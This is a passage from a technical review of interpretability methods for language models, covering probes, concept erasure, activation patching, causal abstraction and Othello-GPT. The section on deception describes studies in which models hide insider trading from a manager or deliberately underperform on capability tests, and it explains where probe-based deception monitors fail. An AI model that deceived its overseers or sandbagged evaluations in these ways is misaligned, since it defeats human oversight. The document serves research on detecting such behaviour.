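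Researchers now design controls around the specific shortcut they suspect a probe might use. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning will lead to a correct answer when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The control therefore shuffles the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes beat their controls on AUROC, which is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 for guessing). The average margin was 0.28 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

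*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, takes high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. That seems too strong, because a control task can expose memorisation but cannot detect when the probe has learned a different property that correlates with the intended one.

### Charging for effort

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) proposed a score that reflects both the probe's final accuracy and how hard the labels are to learn. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, which she must send to Bob in as few bits as possible.

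In the simpler of the two methods, Alice sends the labels in blocks. Bob has no trained probe for the first block, so each label takes log₂K bits, where K is the number of possible labels. Both then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to compress the next one. Before each later block, they retrain on everything sent so far. Each block after the first takes as many bits as the probe's total loss on it.

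Suppose, using invented figures, that there are 1,000 yes-or-no labels to encode. The first 100 take 1 bit each. A probe trained on those reduces the next 300 to 0.5 bits each, and a probe trained on all 400 reduces the last 600 to 0.2 bits each. The total is 100 + 150 + 120 = 370 bits. If the labels were random, training a probe would not help, and the total would be about 1,000 bits. A probe that needs many examples uses more bits in the early blocks, which raises its total even if it is very accurate by the end.

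Voita and Titov applied description length to Hewitt and Liang's task. On ELMo's word embeddings, which don't yet take context into account, a large probe was more accurate on the random labels (96.3%) than on the real parts of speech (93.7%). But the random labels had the longer description length, as they should, at 302 kilobits against 173. On the first layer the gap grew to 515 against 96. Of ten probe designs tested on the word embeddings, eight were more accurate on the random labels, but none gave them a shorter description length.

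They also replaced all of ELMo's weights above the word embeddings with random ones. Accuracy on parts of speech fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but the description grew by about half, from 192 to 294 kilobits.

Description length is probably the best available measure of how easily a property can be extracted from activations, but it measures this for a probe that learns from labels. The model's later layers process the activations with fixed weights and no labels, so how easily a property can be extracted may differ between the probe and those layers.

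### A probe for whole sentence trees

Syntax concerns how words group together, unlike part of speech, which is a property of a single word. Linguists draw a sentence as a tree in which each word is attached to the word it depends on. In "The chef who went to the store was out of food", "chef" is attached to "was", even though "store" is the word right before "was". The distance between two words is the number of links between them in the tree, which is 1 for "chef" and "was" and 4 for "store" and "was". Given all such distances, one can redraw the tree by joining every pair of words at distance 1.

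Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for these distances in the geometry of activations. Their structural probe is a matrix B that transforms the activation h of each word. Training chooses B so that, for each pair of words i and j in sentences that linguists have parsed,

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ number of links between i and j

The same matrix B has to work for every sentence. For a new sentence, one transforms the activations with B and joins the words into the tree with the shortest total length. A second matrix makes the squared length of each transformed activation match the word's depth, which is its distance from the top of the tree.

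Trees fit squared distances better than ordinary ones. Suppose a verb has three dependents, each one link from the verb and two links from one another. With ordinary distances, any two dependents would have to lie on exactly opposite sides of the verb, and three points can't all do that. With squared distances, the verb can be at (0, 0, 0) and the dependents at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Each dependent is then at a squared distance of 1 from the verb and 2 from each of the others. Hewitt reports in the post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* that the squared version also worked considerably better in practice.

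Hewitt and Manning found suitable matrices for ELMo and BERT but not for the baselines, one of which was ELMo's word embeddings alone. The failure on word embeddings shows that the probe can't parse sentences from a list of words. According to Oliver's Notes, a personal website, the probe recovered 79.8% of the links from the seventh layer of the smaller BERT and 82.5% from the fifteenth layer of the larger one. Hewitt also tried a few sentences in which more and more plural nouns separated a singular subject from its verb. The distance the probe measured between the subject and verb stayed small in these examples.

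The probe may still be using more than syntax. Chefs often run out of food and stores often sell it, so a probe could predict many of the links from meaning alone. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) checked this by training probes on normal English and testing them on grammatical sentences with invented words, in the style of Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". All the probes did worse, one kind by an average of 15 percentage points. Most still beat the baselines, but by a much smaller margin. The original result therefore reflected both syntax and which words tend to go together.

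Researchers still use structural probes on newer models. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) fits one at each stage of the residual stream and scores it separately for each of 42 grammatical relations. The probe is trained without relation labels, so the scores can show that some relations are easier to read than others.

### Simple or complex probes

Pimentel and colleagues conclude from the information bound that, contrary to common practice, researchers should always use the most accurate probe available, however complex, because it gives the tightest bound. Hewitt and Liang had asked whether a successful probe shows that the activations encode the property or has just learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues call this a false choice, because a probe can learn the task from the activations only if they contain the information.

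This is correct as a point about information. But their own argument implies that the information was bound to be there, and someone who asks whether a model encodes syntax usually wants to know whether the model has done some of the parsing. A complex probe can do that parsing itself. A large enough probe would learn to parse from the raw text if it had enough labels.

Researchers who prefer simple probes must still justify using only linear ones. One justification is that each neuron in a transformer begins by taking a weighted sum of its inputs, so a linear probe computes only what a single neuron could compute in one step. But most activations pass through many later layers, which could combine their values in ways that no linear probe can. The number of layers in a probe is also a poor measure of its complexity, because a single hidden layer with enough units can approximate any reasonable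 function.

Harding suggests that researchers use probes for two purposes. One is to stand in for the rest of the model, in which case the probe should be able to do roughly what the later layers can do, and no more. The other is to find the layers worth examining. A severely limited probe is best for this, even if the model itself decodes the information in a more complicated way, because a powerful probe would succeed at nearly every layer. Much of the dispute over how powerful probes should be disappears once researchers state which purpose they are using a probe for.

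The choice between linear and non-linear probes also makes less difference in practice than one might expect. Hewitt and Liang's two types differed by 0.1 points on parts of speech. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), adding a hidden layer raised the accuracy for one transformer from 0.961 to 0.969, but did not help where linear probes did badly. Results are hard to interpret when only a complex probe succeeds, because the information is present in the activations but the model may not use it.

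### Looking for a direction of truth

Grammatical number has a clear definition and plenty of labelled examples. Truth is more important and much harder to isolate.

*The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) was an early attempt to decode whether a statement is true from a language model's activations. Azaria and Mitchell collected true and false statements about topics such as cities, animals and chemical elements, and trained a small non-linear network to classify them from the activations. They tested the network on a topic left out of its training to make sure it had not just learned facts about one topic. Its average accuracy was 71% to 83%, depending on the language model.

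Burns and colleagues wanted to avoid labels, since people can't label statements whose truth they don't know. Their method, from *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), uses the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. For each question they recorded one activation with the answer "yes" and another with "no". They then trained a probe to give these two activations probabilities p₊ and p₋ that make the following loss small:

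(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalizes a probe that outputs 0.5 for everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the method was about 4 percentage points more accurate on average than the models' own answers.

The method has the same weakness as Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence condition, because "what most people would say", like truth, picks out exactly one of two opposite answers. Farquhar and colleagues proved in 2023 that arbitrary features can satisfy the loss as well as truth does. When they added one of two irrelevant words to each question at random, the method often learned to tell the words apart and ignored the answers.

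In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark returned to using labels, with a dataset of simple true and false statements. Their probe was the direction between the average activation for true statements and the average for false ones. In larger models, a direction found with one kind of statement often worked for another. For example, a direction found from number comparisons also separated correct from incorrect Spanish translations. This transfer is better evidence that the direction tracks truth than success on a single topic, because fewer other properties could separate the true statements from the false ones in both sets.

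### The failure on negated statements

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann tested the methods of Azaria and Mitchell and of Burns and colleagues, and found the drop in accuracy on negated statements mentioned earlier, from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. Millière and Buckner describe this result as worse than chance and suggest that the probes had learned something like "is a simple, positive sentence found on Wikipedia".

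The size of the drop suggests what went wrong. A probe that ignored the word "not" would misclassify nearly every negated statement, labeling "Paris is not the capital of France" as true, for example. A probe that labeled all negated statements false would be right about half the time. Scores of 40% to 60% could come from a mixture of these two behaviors, neither of which has much to do with whether a statement is true.

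Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler offered an explanation in *Truth is Universal* (2024). They found that two directions matter. Along one, g, true statements lie on the same side whether or not they contain a negation. Along the other, n, the sides swap when the statement is negated. Leaving out everything else, and writing t = 1 for true statements and t = −1 for false ones, the activations are

- plain statements: t(g + n)
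- negated statements: t(g − n)

A probe trained only on plain statements will use the direction g + n, which best separates true from false. If g and n are perpendicular, with lengths 1 and 2, the dot product with g + n is t(1 + 4) = 5t for a plain statement and t(1 − 4) = −3t for a negated one. Because the sign changes, the probe misclassifies every negated statement. Training on both kinds cancels n and leaves g, which works for both.

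Models may therefore still have a general direction for truth despite the negation failure. The failure shows that a probe learns whatever best separates its training examples, and that its score on similar examples will not reveal whether it has learned something other than truth. Negation was an easy confound to find because everyone knows how "not" affects truth. A direction that tracked what reliable sources tend to say would pass the negation test, so researchers would need Herrmann and Levinstein's other conditions to distinguish it from truth.

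### From false statements to deception

A model can write something false without deceiving anyone, for instance in a story or by mistake, so since 2025 some researchers have tried to detect deception itself. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the safety laboratory Apollo Research trained linear probes on the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B. One training set contrasted the model's activations when it was told to be honest with its activations when it was told to lie about simple facts. They then tested the probes in situations unlike the training, where the model hid insider trading from its manager or deliberately did badly on a test of its abilities.

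The probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary conversations, they detected 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues still judged them insufficient as a robust defence. False alarms are one reason. If 100 responses in a million were deceptive, the probes would detect nearly all of them but would also flag about 10,000 honest ones, so only about 1% of the flagged responses would be deceptive.

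A broader test gave less favourable results. *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025) collected 72,863 honest and lying responses from four open-weight models, varying both the reason for lying and what the lie was about. The detection methods tested, which included probes, consistently missed certain kinds of lie. They had most trouble when nobody could tell from the transcript alone that the model was lying, which is when people would want to look inside the model. The more successful probes may be detecting situations that look deceptive, which a careful reader of the transcript could often recognise too.

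### What a probe cannot settle

If a probe scores well on new examples, and much better than it does with random labels or an untrained network, then training has made some property easy to read from the activations. To show that this is the labeled property, a researcher also needs examples that separate it from the properties the probe might be detecting instead, as the Jabberwocky sentences and the negated statements did. There is no complete list of these alternatives, so one that nobody has tested could still explain the score.

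A failure settles less, since the property may be stored in another form, at a different token, or in the relation between two activations.

Even a perfect probe for the right property would not test Harding's use criterion. A probe can probably tell from the activation for "keys" that the word begins with "k", which has no bearing on whether the next verb should be "are". The probe's score can't distinguish such unused information from information the model relies on, because the probe replaces the later layers that would use it. To test for use, a researcher has to leave those layers in place and change the activation.

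## Changing activations to test whether information is used

The most direct change is to remove the information. If BERT gives "waves" a higher probability than "wave" because its activations encode a singular subject, removing that information should make it get more verbs wrong. A researcher can also replace an activation with one from another sentence, or shift it in a chosen direction, and check whether the output changes to match what the new activation is thought to encode.

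### Erasing a property

Iterative null-space projection, which Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, erases a property in rounds:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the activations.
2. Subtract from every activation its component along the probe's direction, so that this probe can no longer tell the labels apart.
3. Train a new probe on the edited activations and repeat, until no linear probe beats always guessing the commonest label.

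In the invented example of "keys" and "key", the activations were (2, 5, 1) and (−1, 5, −0.5), and the probe's direction was (0.6, 0, 0.8). Removing that direction leaves (0.8, 5, −0.6) and (−0.4, 5, 0.3). Both now have a dot product of 0 with the direction, but a second probe could still separate them along (0.8, 0, −0.6). Removing this second direction as well turns both into (0, 5, 0).

A single step would have been enough if it had removed the direction in which the original activations differ, (3, 0, 1.5). Both activations would then have become (0, 5, 0). Mean projection does this with the difference between the classes' average activations. It needs fewer steps than removing probe directions because a probe's direction only has to separate the classes, and may not be the direction in which they differ.

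Nora Belrose and colleagues proved in *LEACE* (2023) that averages are the right thing to equalise. No linear classifier can do better than a constant guess if, and only if, every class has the same average activation. One half of this is easy to see. A linear classifier's average output for a class is its output for the class's average activation, so equal averages mean equal average outputs. With the usual loss functions, scattering the outputs around that common value can't reduce the loss. Their method, also called LEACE, replaces the rounds of training with a formula:

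x → x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average of all activations, W rescales them so that they vary equally in every direction, P keeps only the part that correlates with the labels, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. This is the linear edit that equalises the averages while moving the activations least.

The guarantee covers only linear classifiers. A network's later layers are non-linear and could use other differences between two classes, such as how widely each spreads around the same average. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) uses LEACE as its main eraser but points out that even a linear score can sometimes rank one class above the other after their averages match.

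### What BERT needs to predict words

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used iterative projection to test which properties BERT relies on. They erased a property from the activations that feed BERT's word-prediction layer and measured how many words BERT still predicted correctly. In the main experiment, the input included the word BERT had to predict, so its accuracy was 94% before any erasure. Because any large edit might lower accuracy, they also removed the same number of random directions as a control.

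| Property erased | Probe accuracy before | Commonest label | Directions removed | Words right after erasure | Words right after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (45 types) | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
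| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could read phrase boundaries well, but erasing them slightly raised BERT's accuracy. Across the six properties, the probe's accuracy did not predict how much accuracy BERT lost. Erasing four of the properties did reduce BERT's accuracy. The other two are closely related, and Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used them in earlier layers. The study shows that a good probe score does not imply that the network uses the information at that point. It provides little evidence about how common unused information is, although people often cite it as showing that decodable information is usually unused.

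The first row also shows that the method was imprecise. It removed 738 of the 768 dimensions of BERT's activations, which left almost nothing, and removing random directions did nearly as much damage. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment for grammatical relations and both sets of parts of speech. For two of these three properties, random removal did more damage than erasure by iterative projection, so the drop in accuracy after erasure was not evidence that BERT used the property.

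Mean projection and LEACE removed at most 45 directions and passed the same check every time. Erasing grammatical relations with LEACE lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 86.8%, while random removal lowered it only to 93.7%. BERT therefore uses grammatical relations, but losing them lowers accuracy by about 7 points, compared with 87 points in the original experiment. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also gave the correct labels back to the edited model and retrained its last step. Accuracy recovered to about 97% after LEACE but only to 87% after iterative projection, which had evidently destroyed other information. They did not have the data to retest phrase boundaries.

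### Following grammatical number from noun to verb

Naming words draws on many properties at once, so subject-verb agreement, which depends much more specifically on grammatical number, is a sharper test. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) gave BERT Wikipedia sentences with the verb blanked out, similar to "The boy that holds the keys ___ to the movies". BERT succeeds if it assigns a higher probability to "goes" than to "go".

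Erasing number from the subject noun made BERT worse at this task, but only in the first eight of its twelve layers. Erasing number at the blank made it worse only after the ninth layer. By then, it seems, the information had moved from the noun to the blank, where BERT needed it. Lasri and colleagues tested how it got there by switching off attention to the noun. Accuracy fell by about 10 points when only the blank could not attend to the noun, and by up to 40 points when no token could, so a large part of the information must travel through other words in the sentence.

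They also applied the eraser for verbs to nouns, and the eraser for nouns to the blank. Neither had much effect, which suggests that the erasers don't simply wreck activations, since that would have done harm anywhere. BERT also seems to have separate vehicles for the number of a noun and the number of a verb, because an eraser built from nouns and verbs together damaged only the nouns. Probing had not revealed this, since a single linear probe could read number almost perfectly from the same mixed data.

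This is good evidence that Harding's use criterion is met, but erasure shows only that the model does worse without the information. A stronger test replaces the encoded value with a different one and checks whether the model's output changes to match.

### Patching and steering

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates activation patching with two landmarks. A researcher runs a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves the activation at one place, such as the output of an attention head. The researcher then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" and replaces the activation at the same place with the saved one. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", that place carries information that affects the answer.

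The activation could carry the tower's identity, the fact that it is in France, or just an instruction to write "Paris", and this result doesn't distinguish between them. Other prompts could. If the activation carries the tower's identity, inserting it while the model processes a question about the Colosseum's age should change that answer too. A patch that doesn't change the output is also hard to interpret, because components that are normally inactive sometimes take over when a researcher interferes with another.

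A researcher can also patch along a single direction v of length 1 and leave the rest of the activation alone:

patched activation = x + (v·x′ − v·x)v

Here x is the original activation and x′ is the one from the other run. Patching "keys" into "key" along (0.6, 0, 0.8) adds 2.0 − (−1.0) = 3 times the direction. The result is (0.8, 5, 1.9), the same edited activation as in the first example.

Steering adds a chosen multiple of the direction to the activations and needs no activations from a second run. It is the weakest of these tests because it shows that later layers respond to the direction, but not that they depend on it in ordinary use. Adding a large enough vector in almost any direction will change the output, so the fair comparison is with random vectors of the same length.

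### Interchange interventions

Atticus Geiger and colleagues have extended patching to test whether a network implements a whole algorithm. Under their theory of causal abstraction, it does if changing the network's states has the same effects as changing the algorithm's variables. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) offers this theory as a common language for interpretability research, to guard against "just-so" stories unconnected to a model's internal workings.

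Suppose that a network adds three numbers, and that a researcher thinks it adds the first two and then adds the third. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, the first partial sum, and the researcher has a candidate for the state that holds it. An interchange intervention tests this:

1. Run the network on 1, 2 and 3. The partial sum should be 3, and the output is 6.
2. Run it on 4, 5 and 6 and save the candidate state. The partial sum should be 9, and the output is 15.
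3. Run it on 1, 2 and 3 again, but put the saved state in place of the original one.

If the researcher is right, the network will add 9 and 3 and output 12, which is the correct answer to neither question. Other outputs would point to other explanations:

| Output | What the replaced state seems to carry |
|---|---|
| 6 | Nothing that the rest of the network uses |
| 9 | One of the three numbers |
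| 12 | Two of the three numbers, or their sum |
| 15 | All three numbers, or the final answer |

An output of 12 is consistent with the state carrying any two of the three numbers, because each number in the second run is 3 larger than its counterpart in the first. Saving the state from a run on 4, 6 and 9 instead would distinguish these possibilities. The output should then be 13 if the state holds the sum of the first two numbers, 15 for the first and third, and 16 for the second and third. An output of 13 would still not prove that the network had already done the addition, since a state that carried 4 and 6 separately would give the same result.

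Researchers therefore run many interchanges and measure interchange accuracy, the percentage in which the network's output matches the algorithm's output after the equivalent replacement. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) say in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that at 100% the algorithm is a faithful explanation of the network's behaviour under the interchanges tested, but that 100% is uncommon in practice.

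### Learning where the variable is

The candidate state need not be a neuron or a layer. It may be a few directions that cut across many neurons, and distributed alignment search finds them by training. It learns a rotation R of the activation, after which a fixed set of coordinates is supposed to hold the variable. An interchange then rotates both activations, swaps those coordinates and rotates back:

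new activation = R⁻¹[(I − D)R·x + D·R·x′]

The matrix D selects the coordinates to swap. Training adjusts R to make the network give the algorithm's answers as often as possible, while the network's weights stay fixed. The researcher then measures interchange accuracy on new pairs of inputs.

Wu and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2, using sentences in which two people appear and one then gives something to the other. For example, the model should continue "Anna and Tom met at the park, and Tom handed the ball to" with "Anna". One possible algorithm is to check whether the repeated name came first or second, then pick the other name. They searched for a single direction that encodes this position. In the residual stream after GPT-2's eighth layer, counting from zero, they found one with an interchange accuracy of 70%. The best direction among the neurons of that layer's feed-forward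 network reached only 4%.

The 70% figure is reasonable evidence that GPT-2 keeps track of position there. But the search optimises for edits that produce the right output, so it may find a direction that controls the output but that GPT-2 doesn't normally use.

### Edits that leave the normal range

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that an edit can easily produce an activation that no input would. Suppose that the activations for one class fill a disc of radius 1, with one activation at the right edge, (1, 0), and another at the top, (0, 1). Combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the disc. With enough swaps, this happens for any shape except a box lined up with the axes. Grant and colleagues also found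 such activations with three methods in real use, including distributed alignment search.

They do not conclude that the methods are invalid. If the unusual part of the activation has no effect on later layers, it does not undermine a claim about the output. But if it triggers a normally inactive mechanism, the output may change exactly as the researcher predicted for a reason unrelated to how the network usually works. As a partial remedy, they penalized departures from natural activations during the search. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, this reduced the problem without making the interventions less accurate.

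Makelov and colleagues built a tiny network in which the worst case happens. It takes a number x and has three hidden units with values x, 0 and x. The output is 0 times the first unit, plus 2 times the second, plus the third, so it is always x. Only the third unit contributes to the output. The first has no connection to it, and the second is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is always 0.

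Now patch from a run on 5 into a run on 1, along the direction that combines the first two units equally:

- hidden units on input 1: (1, 0, 1), output 1
- hidden units on input 5: (5, 0, 5), output 5
- after the patch: (3, 2, 1), output (2 × 2) + 1 = 5

The network behaves as if its input were 5, although the patch did not change the unit that carries the input. The difference between the two runs came from the first unit, but the direction includes both units, so patching in that difference activated the second unit. No input could have produced the activations (3, 2, 1).

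In GPT-2, they found the same pattern among the feed-forward neurons of the eighth layer. They measured how much of the gap between the model's scores for the two names a patch closes, where more than 100% means the model scores the wrong name higher. Patching along the direction they had learned closed 46.7% of the gap, but only 13.5% after they removed the part of the direction that has no connection to the output. Patching all the neurons at once widened the gap by 8%. Patching along a direction in the residual stream closed 140.7% of the gap, and 127.5% without the disconnected part.

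There are many opportunities for such accidents. The layer has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its activations have no effect on anything later. Makelov and colleagues think dormant pathways may also explain why researchers could change a model's "knowledge" of facts by editing layers that did not seem to store it.

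### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call these results an interpretability illusion. Wu and colleagues, who include the inventors of distributed alignment search, reject that label and consider such cases normal for distributed representations. They also argue that the test for illusions rejects good directions. For example, the third unit in the tiny network carries the input, but if the disconnected part of its direction is removed, a patch from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5.

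That calculation depends on leaving the remaining direction at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues' code does, gives 5 again, and the same is true for what remains of the misleading direction. With or without rescaling, the network is too small for this test to separate good directions from bad ones, because it has only one output.

The other objections are stronger. The feed-forward patch flipped GPT-2's answer in only 4.2% of cases, and Wu and colleagues conclude that it failed to find anything. Closing half of a gap can mean very little, since lowering the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 would be enough. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components often contribute to the same task, so one that closes half the gap may still be important. In a further experiment, Makelov and colleagues had learned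 each direction from a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may only return the second fact's answer, and would probably fail on any other pair.

Both sides find the position of the name in GPT-2's residual stream, and neither thinks that the feed-forward neurons carry it. They disagree about whether a careful user of the method would have been misled. Patching the larger component that contains the direction seems to work as a safeguard in both examples. Replacing the first two units of the tiny network gives (5, 0, 1) and leaves the output at 1, just as replacing all the feed-forward neurons failed to help in GPT-2. If patching a direction has an effect that patching the whole component lacks, the edit has probably created that effect. The component could instead contain two real signals that always cancel out, which Makelov and colleagues consider possible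 but implausible as a general explanation.

### Maps that can fit any algorithm

Distributed alignment search only rotates activations, but the definition of causal abstraction allows more complex maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task, so a match does not show which algorithm the network uses.

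The theorem also assumes that there are no more possible inputs than whole numbers, which is true of text. Different inputs must produce different activations in every layer, and each layer must have some activation that leads to each possible output. The network must also have enough room to lay out the algorithm's steps in order. These are mild conditions for a large model. Roughly, the theorem holds because a map of unlimited power can do all of the algorithm's computation itself. It can identify the input from its activation, compute what the algorithm would output, and choose an edited activation that makes the network produce that output.

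The experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that could not do the task. Sutter and colleagues used the problem of the two names and models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With a non-linear map, interchange accuracy reached 100% even for models with random weights. The largest model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map fitted it almost perfectly at every checkpoint. Rotations, by contrast, came close to a perfect fit only once the model had finished training, and their interchange accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy on the task.

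The old objection to powerful probes also applies to learned interventions, because they contain a trained component that can solve the task itself. This is true even though the network produces the output, which makes an intervention seem more trustworthy than a probe. Restricting the trained component to rotations helps only if the network encodes the variable linearly, which is one of the things a researcher might want to find out. Even rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may have learned part of the task.

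Testing on new material is a more promising safeguard. When Sutter and colleagues tested the non-linear map on names it had not been trained on, its accuracy was low. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists for a given set of inputs, but not that anyone could learn one that also works on other inputs. High accuracy on new names, sentence patterns and tasks is therefore much better evidence than high accuracy alone.

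### Benchmarks

Several benchmarks now compare these methods on common tasks. In 2024 Aryaman Arora, Dan Jurafsky and Christopher Potts released CausalGym, which measures how well each method can change a Pythia model's choice between two grammatical forms. Distributed alignment search did best. The researchers also used Hewitt and Liang's control with arbitrary labels, because a learned edit can succeed by memorising. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, from 2025, has a track for locating the variables of a known algorithm, where distributed alignment search also did best.

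AxBench, also from 2025, scores methods for steering Google's Gemma 2 models towards a given concept. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than any of the edits to activations. This result matters more for controlling a model than for learning what it represents. A high score on any of these benchmarks shows that a method can change the output, but the tiny network showed that a direction can do this even when the model doesn't use it.

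### Readable at step 1,000, but not steerable

*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) tested whether a direction that a probe can read also affects the model's output. The study used six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints between step 1,000 and the end of training at step 143,000. For each of four families of tasks, Xun trained a linear probe to read a target variable from the residual stream. Xun then added the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, to the activation and measured how much the model's score for the designated answer changed relative to the best alternative. Xun compared this change with the effect of random directions of the same length. The thresholds and decision rules were fixed before data collection.

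At step 1,000, the probes already had an AUROC of at least 0.99 for every model, while the three largest models' own answers were barely better than chance. Steering had no detectable effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint. In four of the other five, all within the first 2,000 steps, it pushed the output the wrong way. The only significant success was in the largest model at step 8,000, and the effect was gone by step 16,000. With this threshold, about two of 48 results would look significant by chance. Xun concludes that models become readable long before anyone can steer them, and that probes may work well for detecting information but poorly for changing a model's output.

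This is the work of one author. A replication on two OLMo-2 models gave results in the same direction, but Xun's own rules classed them as weak. The probes were nearly perfect by step 1,000, when a model has learned very little, so they may be detecting something superficial, such as the wording of the prompt. This is more likely because Xun's tasks are controlled contrasts in the format of the answer. The earliest checkpoint is step 1,000, so there is no comparison with an untrained model, which might have scored nearly as well.

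The measurements also became less precise as the models grew. For the two largest models, the noise floor was roughly twice the largest effect Xun found anywhere. Xun treats effects below the floor as unresolved, so for those models the study can't distinguish a small effect from none.

Xun tried only one kind of edit, at one place in the network. Larger pushes in the same direction also made no difference, so the problem was not that the edit was too small. But the direction may have been wrong. Suppose that a later neuron has weights (0.8, 0, −0.6). Its value is 1.0 for "keys" and −0.5 for "key", so it responds to grammatical number. Yet adding any amount of the probe's direction, (0.6, 0, 0.8), changes its value by a multiple of (0.8 × 0.6) − (0.6 × 0.8) = 0. Steering along that direction therefore has no effect on the neuron, even though the probe classifies number perfectly and the neuron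 uses it. Adding the difference between the two words' activations, (3, 0, 1.5), would raise the neuron's value by 1.5. Repeating Xun's experiment with the difference between class averages would show whether the models don't use the variable or use it along a different direction.

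## Networks trained in small worlds where the truth is known

An edit that has no effect, like most of Xun's, is hard to interpret in a model trained on a huge body of text, because nobody knows what such a model ought to represent. It is also hard to know what the model has memorised. Millière and Buckner remark that plausible chess moves are not very impressive from a model whose training data contain thousands of chess games.

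Some researchers therefore train networks from scratch in a closed domain such as a board game. A short program can work out the true state after every move, so the labels for a probe are always correct and need no manual work. The researchers also choose the training data, so they can leave out part of the domain and test the network on that part.

### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap a straight line of one or more opposing discs between itself and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves does not directly show who holds which square.

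Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT to predict the next move in a game of Othello from the list of moves so far. Each of the 60 playable squares was a token with a random starting embedding. The network was given no information about the board, such as the fact that C4 is next to B4. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 championship games.

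In new games, the top prediction of the random-move version was illegal 0.01% of the time. The figure was 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible first moves, and its error rate was 0.02%.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. These are the error rates at the best layer:

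| Probe | Untrained network | Championship games | Random-move games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| One hidden layer | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

*Agentic Large Language Models* raises the common concern that the non-linear probe, rather than the network, may have computed the board. The comparison with the untrained network partly addresses this concern, because that network's activations also contain information about the moves, yet the same probe could recover little of the board from them.

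To test whether the network uses the board, Li and colleagues changed the activation at the latest move until the probe's output for one square changed to a different colour. They repeated the edit at several successive layers, because later layers also use activations that still encode the old board. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting both illegal moves it included and legal moves it missed. The network averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. On a second set of 1,000 boards that no legal game could reach, errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

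The second result is stronger because no game in the training data could have led to those boards. The procedure also chose edits only to change the probe's reading and, unlike distributed alignment search, did not optimise for the moves it was meant to explain. After an edit, the activation misrepresents the game actually played, and the network makes the mistakes we would expect if the false board were the real one. This comes close to meeting Harding's misrepresentation criterion, although her test corrects an error instead of creating one.

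### "Mine" and "yours"

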